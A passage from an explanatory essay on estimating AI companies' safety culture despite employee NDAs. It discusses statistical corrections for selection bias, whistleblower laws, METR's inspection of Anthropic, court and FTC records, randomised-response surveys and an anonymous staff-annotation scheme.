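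The review recommends using at least three lists so that researchers can check how the lists depend on one another. A forecaster could add leaks as a third list alongside letters and interviews, but most leaks are anonymous. The forecaster can't count the overlap without knowing whether the source of a leak also signed the letter.

Public criticism of AI companies also tends to prompt more, as when Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Jacob Coxon's warning. A list of resignation posts and a list of current staff who criticise the company would therefore not be independent.

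Capture-recapture also misses critics who intend to obey a lifetime gag clause, and adding more lists can't fix this. The method estimates how many people could have appeared on a list but happened not to, and these critics have no chance of appearing on any list. If they made up half of the company's critics, the estimate of 48 would cover only the other half, and the real number would be 96.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows a more honest way to report such results, which is to give a separate estimate for each of several strengths of dependence between the lists. For the invented company, there would be 24 unseen critics if the lists were independent. If being on one list tripled the odds of being on the other, there would be 72 unseen critics and 96 in total. If it halved the odds, there would be 12 unseen and 36 in total. The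 estimate therefore ranges from 9% to 24% of leavers.

### Few critics, and critics who repeat one another

These figures also vary by chance. If each of the 40 speakers is an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 45% to 75%. Dividing the odds by a ratio of 4 turns that into a range from 17% to 43%, even if the ratio is exactly right. Real companies have fewer speakers than this. A collection published by AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who speak up, contains six cases from named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports, covering frontier AI companies and big technology companies combined. If three of five speakers were critics, the interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

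People who speak publicly about a company aren't independent sources of evidence. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired at the start of October 2026 all said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this. Suppose a careless company is twice as likely as a careful one to produce such an account. One account would raise a forecaster's estimate that OpenAI is careless from 50% to 67%, and three independent accounts would raise it to 89%. Since these three concern a single episode, the estimate should stay much closer to 67%. Their agreement mainly makes it more likely that the episode happened as they describe.

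The June 2024 open letter had 13 signers but made one argument, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signers gave few details. A forecaster would learn more from two people on different teams who each described a different skipped test.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) evaluates a biased sample by calculating the size of the simple random sample that would be expected to have the same average error. If 27% of the company's leavers are really critical, a figure of 60% based on the testimony of 40 people is wrong by 33 points. A random sample of about two leavers would be expected to have the same average error.

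AIWI is running an anonymous survey of employees at six leading AI companies. Anonymity should help it reach people who would never speak under their own names, but it doesn't remove selection bias, because employees still choose whether to take part and worried ones may be more willing to. AIWI also says it won't compare or rank the companies.

### Worried leavers and unsafe companies

A perfect correction would tell the forecaster how many leavers are critical of the company, but that may not reflect how well the company handles safety. People who understand a danger tend to worry about it more. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote when he resigned that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were locked in a race. If he was right, Anthropic could have more worried leavers than OpenAI even if Anthropic behaved better.

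Suppose one company hires people who care deeply about safety and runs every test it has promised, but half of the employees who leave still think it should do more. Another company hires people who rarely think about safety and skips a third of its promised tests, and only a tenth of those who leave are critical. Even with complete testimony from both groups, an analyst would wrongly rate the second company's safety culture higher.

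The forecaster can reduce this error by counting reported events instead of opinions. A witness's anxiety affects their opinion of the company much more than their account of whether managers released a model that had failed the company's own test. But NDAs keep witnesses from disclosing this kind of detail, which leaves even fewer reports to count and makes the statistical methods even less reliable.

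### The case for leaving the estimate uncorrected

Some statisticians would advise the forecaster not to correct the 60% figure. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, found that when the correction term is too closely correlated with the other variables in the equation, the simplest robust choice is to analyse the observed cases without it. Wolfolds and Siegel's simulations support this advice. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954 but later considered the resulting ranges too wide to be useful.

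A correction also lets analysts bias the result, perhaps without noticing. An analyst who distrusts the company can choose a ratio of one half and report 75%, while one who admires it can choose 10 and report 13%. An uncorrected count would at least give both the same figure.

The 60% figure also depends on a choice of assumption. It is correct only if critics and contented leavers are equally likely to speak, which would be a coincidence at a company with a non-disparagement clause. Manski points out that researchers often assume data are missing at random because this gives a single answer, a temptation he calls "the lure of incredible certitude". He adds that the assumption is rarely believable outside an ideal experiment.

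Uncorrected figures might still be good enough for following changes over time. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response by the operators of a large vaccination survey to criticism of their results, argues that "no one number" can sum up whether a survey suits every purpose, and that a survey that gets the level wrong may still be suitable for tracking trends.

The uncorrected share of critics among former employees who speak can show trends if the bias stays the same, but gag clauses change. Suppose 27% of the employees who leave each year are critical of the company, and under a harsh clause critics and contented leavers are equally likely to speak. About 27% of the speakers would then be critical. If the company dropped the clause and critics became four times as likely to speak as contented leavers, about 60% of the speakers would be critical. An analyst who followed the uncorrected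 share would report that criticism had more than doubled, although the share of critics among all leavers had not changed.

Cochran's objection also matters less if the forecaster goes beyond the worst case. A range from 6% to 96% is of little use, but readers can dispute the assumptions behind a range if the forecaster states them.

### Reporting a range and widening the forecast

*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* explains that researchers who know nothing about the people left out of a sample can only vary their assumptions, which come from guesses or similar studies, and show how the answer changes. For the invented company, a forecaster might write: "Between 27% and 75% of leavers are probably critical. The lower figure applies if critics are four times as likely to speak as contented leavers, and the higher one if they are half as likely."

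Reporting the point at which the conclusion changes also helps. The observed odds that a leaver is critical are 1.5, so most leavers are critical if critics are less than 1.5 times as likely to speak as contented leavers, and a minority are if the ratio is higher. Readers who know something about the company's contracts can then judge whether the ratio is above 1.5 without redoing the calculation.

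To use the range in a forecast, the forecaster has to say how likely each ratio is. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to a ratio of 4, 30% to a ratio of 1 and 20% to a ratio of one half. Under these ratios, 27%, 60% and 75% of leavers are critical, respectively. If she thinks the chance that the company's safety culture is unsound is 30% in the first case, 60% in the second and 70% in the third, the weighted average is 47%.

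In the earlier example, a sound company kept a costly safety pledge 80% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. With a 0.53 probability that this company is sound, the chance that it keeps a pledge is 0.53 × 0.8 + 0.47 × 0.3, or about 57%. She would have estimated 65% using only a ratio of 4, and 50% using only the uncorrected share.

The 57% chance that the company keeps a single pledge already includes the forecaster's uncertainty about the silent leavers, so she doesn't need to add a margin. The uncertainty matters when several pledges depend on the same safety culture. Suppose the company has made ten. If she treated them as independent, each with a 57% chance of being kept, she would estimate a 12% chance that the company keeps at least eight and a 9% chance that it keeps three or fewer. But the company will probably keep most of them if its culture is sound and break most of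 them if it isn't. Allowing for this raises the two chances to 36% and 31%.

The same correction applies to a catastrophe that could happen only if the company broke three particular pledges. If the three failures were independent, they would occur together about 8% of the time. Because they share a cause that the forecaster can't observe, the right figure is about 17%.

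## Which other evidence can replace the missing testimony?

The ranges for the invented company stayed wide because its former employees' public statements were the only evidence. Other evidence about AI companies doesn't depend on anyone criticising an employer in public. An employee can talk to an official, outside researchers can read a company's files, a court can demand documents, and a survey can collect anonymous answers. How much a forecaster gains from each depends on who sees the information, how much of it they publish, and what the company can do to influence either.

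### Laws that let employees tell officials

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, forbids companies that train the largest AI models from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a "catastrophic risk". These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act. NDAs and non-disparagement clauses cannot block those reports, but they can still stop the same employees from telling a journalist about a danger that breaks no law.

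So SB 53 covers some lawful conduct, but only when the possible harm from a single incident exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause that harm in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large it is.

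Only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents get this protection. That group could be a small safety team or most of the information security staff, and a court may have to decide which. Contractors are not protected, although companies often hire them to probe models for weaknesses.

The part of the law that lets every employee report a breach may matter more to forecasters. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a promised test can therefore contradict the company's account, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as a first, though only the authorities will receive the report.

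The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as having publicly passed that mark. Companies seldom publish the figure, so outsiders can't be sure whose staff the law protects. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue.

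Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel too. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, they must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and give directors a summary every quarter. They must also remind employees of their rights in writing each year. Luskin (2025) thought the whistleblower rules missed the mark overall but considered these reminders a step forward. The reminders could help employees who obey contract terms that no court would enforce.

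The public sees none of these internal reports. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of what employees have reported to the state. Even a bare total would be new information, but the law covers so few companies that officials may have to keep it vague to protect the people who came forward. Forecasters also couldn't use an industry-wide total to compare companies.

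The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since August 2026. No contract can waive a whistleblower's rights under the directive, and people who reasonably believed that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach are not liable for breaking an NDA. The directive protects contractors and both current and former employees. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

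The directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. This excludes most lawful conduct, but the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so careless testing that is legal in most of the United States could be a breach in the EU. Governments send the European Commission yearly statistics on reports and investigations, but not the reports themselves. An engineer working in San Francisco under a Californian contract may get little from these rules, and Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU.

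The main US whistleblower proposals would lower California's threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. Sayidali and colleagues note that US courts have never interpreted that phrase as requiring a catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains a version.

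Grassley's bill would stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights or to force disputes into private arbitration. It protects only reports to managers, officials and members of Congress, so a gag clause could still forbid an interview. The bill doesn't require the government to publish the reports it receives, though a member of Congress who receives one can hold a public hearing.

### What agencies hear and what they publish

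An NDA can deter people from reporting to the government even when it can't legally stop them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists at six organisations for *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). Most of the specialists said that employees may not know that a court would refuse to enforce a broad NDA. Some said that fear of a costly legal fight discourages people, and two mentioned the cost of consulting a lawyer.

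Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate, or had cooperated only in part, because of an NDA. Some NDAs also require signers to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. These signers may answer the FTC's questions only after warning the company under investigation, giving it time to prepare its own answers.

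GAO chose its interviewees by judgement, so its findings can't show how many reports NDAs prevent. They do show that a count of reports to an agency is biased by the same kind of selection as a count of public critics, even if the selection is weaker.

The agencies also publish very little of what they hear. The SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by the end of its 2024 financial year. Awards are 10% to 30% of the money collected, so the total collected in those cases was between $7.3 billion (2.2 ÷ 0.3) and $22 billion (2.2 ÷ 0.1). The SEC won't give the exact figure, because it could help identify companies whose employees had talked.

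Counts of tips can also mislead. SEC officials told GAO that two individuals had sent them more than 14,000 tips in 2024. If California's first annual report shows a jump in complaints about AI companies, a forecaster should check whether the report also shows how many people complained.

### Researchers inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let researchers from METR study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team could see figures for unreleased models but didn't ask to use the models themselves, and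 that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models.

The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

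METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the topics it could and couldn't discuss.

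METR's terms are much better than a former employee's. Barnes pointed out that an ordinary NDA forbids any criticism based on what someone saw at work. METR could publish its main conclusions even when the evidence was secret, and readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Companies could offer departing employees the same arrangement, so that they could state a conclusion about safety without revealing the confidential facts behind it.

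The redactions still limit what forecasters can infer. Suppose a forecaster was 40% sure that Anthropic's progress had doubled. If METR would announce a doubling 90% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement should raise the estimate to 86%. If partial access made false alarms three times as likely, the estimate should rise only to 67%. The redacted pages would help readers judge which false alarm rate is closer to the truth.

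The access also showed how far a company's public account can differ from its private one. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of that report put the central estimate just under two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible but gave readers less reason for concern than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

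Redactions that protect trade secrets don't obviously make a company look safer. A more worrying gap is that, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through METR's review. The check would have covered how Anthropic divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable, the same kind of allocation Jan Leike complained about at OpenAI in 2024. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so the decision doesn't show that the answer was embarrassing, but outsiders still lack a figure that bears directly on safety culture.

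The inspectors also depend on the company. METR said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, the kind of informal pressure Barnes had described two years earlier. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and later turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September that METR was too small, that its staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had.

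Gyges is right about the authority, but METR has still published unwelcome findings. In May 2026 it judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, although it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR has softened other criticisms.

Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is giving a METR team employee-like access because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. In an earlier project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR gave each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public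 evidence METR disclosed but could not edit METR's text.

A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the full November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agreed, the public still wouldn't see the evidence, but the committee could say whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

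### Records that a company must hand over

Courts can obtain testimony that a contract would otherwise suppress. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI with a friendly message and, according to Piper, a mutual non-disparagement agreement. On 1 October 2025 he had to answer questions under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The transcript, which became public about a month later, showed that in 2023 he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", an accusation he had not made publicly.

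Evidence from lawsuits has limits. Sutskever testified that much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked it independently. Musk, who owns a rival AI company, chose the lawsuit's subject, and his lawyers had no particular reason to ask about safety tests. Companies can also ask judges to seal documents, or settle before the other side has read them.

State governments may eventually obtain more evidence. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The tobacco archive became public because states made it a condition of settling, and these states could demand the same of OpenAI.

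The FTC can demand documents and testimony without suing, and an NDA does not excuse anyone from complying. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

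Staff who volunteer information to the FTC are in a weaker position. GAO found that the agency has no power to protect them from retaliation, and that OSHA, which handles retaliation complaints under many federal laws, can't take their complaints. FTC investigations are also confidential. The public usually learns what the agency found only if it brings a case or reaches a settlement, and those findings are mostly about whether the company deceived its customers.

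Anthropic's preparations to go public have produced another kind of record. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, the company said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Companies write these filings themselves, but investors can sue if an important fact is false or missing.

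That threat biases filings toward too many warnings. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, because a company seldom gets into trouble for warning investors too much. A forecaster therefore learns very little from Anthropic's statement that the FTC's investigation could be costly. The statement about the threshold is more informative because it is specific, and a company trying to look safe would have preferred not to make it. The law requires a filing to mention a skipped safety test only if the skipped test would matter to investors.

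### Surveys that companies run

A company can survey all its employees, but it also chooses the questions and decides what to publish. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, released in October 2026, reported that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. This is useful evidence of what insiders think AI will do, but it doesn't show whether their managers listen to them.

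Company surveys can also mislead unintentionally. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about what its models could do. METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the survey was not public, so ordinary readers could not have found the mistake.

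Employees' impressions can also be inaccurate. Brinsa describes informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's chat system, in which staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's progress was only twice as fast. People may do one task 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and colleagues can normally see who reacted, so this method would not work for asking whether managers ignore safety warnings.

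Independent researchers can ask employees whether they feel able to speak up and promise them anonymity. The company then can't edit the results, though it can discourage staff from taking part. AIWI's survey of six AI companies is an example, but AIWI won't publish comparisons between them. If 300 of 1,000 employees respond, the worst-case bounds on the share who feel unable to speak up are still 70 percentage points apart, unless the researchers assume something about the other 700.

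### Randomised response

Anonymous surveys require employees to trust the people running them. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, reduces that need by adding chance to each answer. No single answer then reveals much about the person who gave it, but researchers can still estimate from the total how common something is.

Suppose researchers ask 200 employees, "In the past year, have you seen a manager skip a promised safety test?" Each employee first tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer "yes" whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, they answer honestly.

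Say that 40 of the 200 have seen this happen. About 100 people get heads and say "yes". Of the 100 who get tails, about 20 have seen a skipped test and also say "yes". The researchers receive 120 yeses, or 60%, and can work backwards:

share of yes answers = ½ + ½ × true rate

true rate = 2 × share of yes answers − 1 = 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 20%

A manager who got hold of the answers would learn little about any one person. Only 40 of the 120 people who said "yes" had seen a skipped test, so a "yes" would raise the probability that a person had seen one from 20% to 33%.

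The coin version gives a less precise estimate. With 200 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 34%, compared with about 14% to 26% if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. It needs six times as many people to be as precise, so it suits a company with thousands of staff but is useless for a safety team of ten.

The method also depends on people following the instructions. Some employees who get heads may not want to say "yes" if they haven't seen a skipped test. If ten of the 100 refuse, the researchers get 110 yeses and estimate a rate of 10%, half the true rate. Warner's original design doesn't ask anyone to say something false. A spinner might select the statement "I have seen a skipped test" 70% of the time and "I have not seen a skipped test" 30% of the time, and the employee says only whether the selected statement is true. If the true rate is 20%, then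 38% of answers would be "true" (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), and the researchers can calculate the rate as (0.38 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4.

Neither version persuades a suspicious person to take the survey. It is also unclear whether answering would break an NDA, since a single "yes" reveals almost nothing but the total could reveal something the company considers confidential. Even if answering were a breach, the company would have trouble finding anyone to sue.

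### Letting staff annotate what the company says

In his 2018 blog post *Honest Organizations*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that a company mark certain public statements that it wants others to be able to trust, and let its staff annotate them anonymously. If the company falsely announced that it had run every promised test before a release, an employee who knew could then attach a correction where readers would see it.

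The scheme is attractive because employees' silence would become evidence that a statement is true. Suppose 60 employees know that a statement is false and each has only a 5% chance of saying so. The chance that at least one does is 95% (1 − 0.95^60). If only five know, it falls to 23%. The scheme would therefore work well for claims that much of the company can check, such as how much computing power the safety teams receive, and badly for decisions made in a small meeting.

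Readers would also have to allow for mistaken or malicious annotations. Suppose the company has 2,000 employees and one in a thousand would object to any given statement without good reason. A true statement then attracts two annotations on average, and a false one that 60 people can recognise as false attracts about five. By the same Poisson formula as before, exactly five annotations are about five times as likely if the statement is false as if it is true. Written reasons would help readers sort good objections from bad ones, but could also reveal who wrote them.

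The company keeps much of the control because it chooses which statements to mark and can shut the system down. If it marked its claims about customer numbers but never its claims about testing, readers could conclude what Grossman's buyers did about an unlabeled box. No leading AI company appears to have adopted the scheme, and one that did would also have to exempt annotations from its NDAs.

### Which sources can a company shape least?

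The table ranks these sources by how little a company can influence what the public sees, starting with the least.

| Source | Who sees the information | What reaches the public | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent anonymous surveys, including randomised response | Researchers, who may not know any one person's true answer | Totals | Who takes part; few people at any one company |
| Court records | The parties and the judge | Testimony and documents that the judge doesn't seal | The lawsuit decides the subject; settlements can end disclosure |
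| Agency investigations | Agency staff | Allegations and findings, if there is a case | Long delays; narrow legal questions |
| Whistleblower reports | Officials | Yearly totals at most in California; sometimes direct disclosure in the EU | Fear, NDAs and gaps in the law for lawful dangers |
| Outside inspection, as by METR | Inspectors | Conclusions and whatever evidence survives redaction | The company controls access |
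| Annotated statements | Staff and readers | The statements and the objections | The company chooses the statements |
| Securities filings | Everyone | The whole filing | The company's wording; too many generic warnings |
| Company-run surveys | The company | Whatever it selects | The company's questions and sample |

Some of these rankings are debatable. A judge can order a company to produce a document that it would never show METR. But a lawsuit may take years to reach events that are already old, while METR could look at Anthropic's current research within weeks. An annotation scheme would rank higher if an independent body ran it and picked the statements.

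Sources near the top also tend to give less detail. A survey might show that a fifth of staff had seen a test skipped, but not which test or what happened next. An inspector or a court would then have to find that out.

Inspection could rank higher in the table if Congress took the decision about access away from the companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer in December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to the publication Transformer. Unlike METR, those evaluators would not need an invitation, but forecasters would benefit only if the government published the evaluators' findings.
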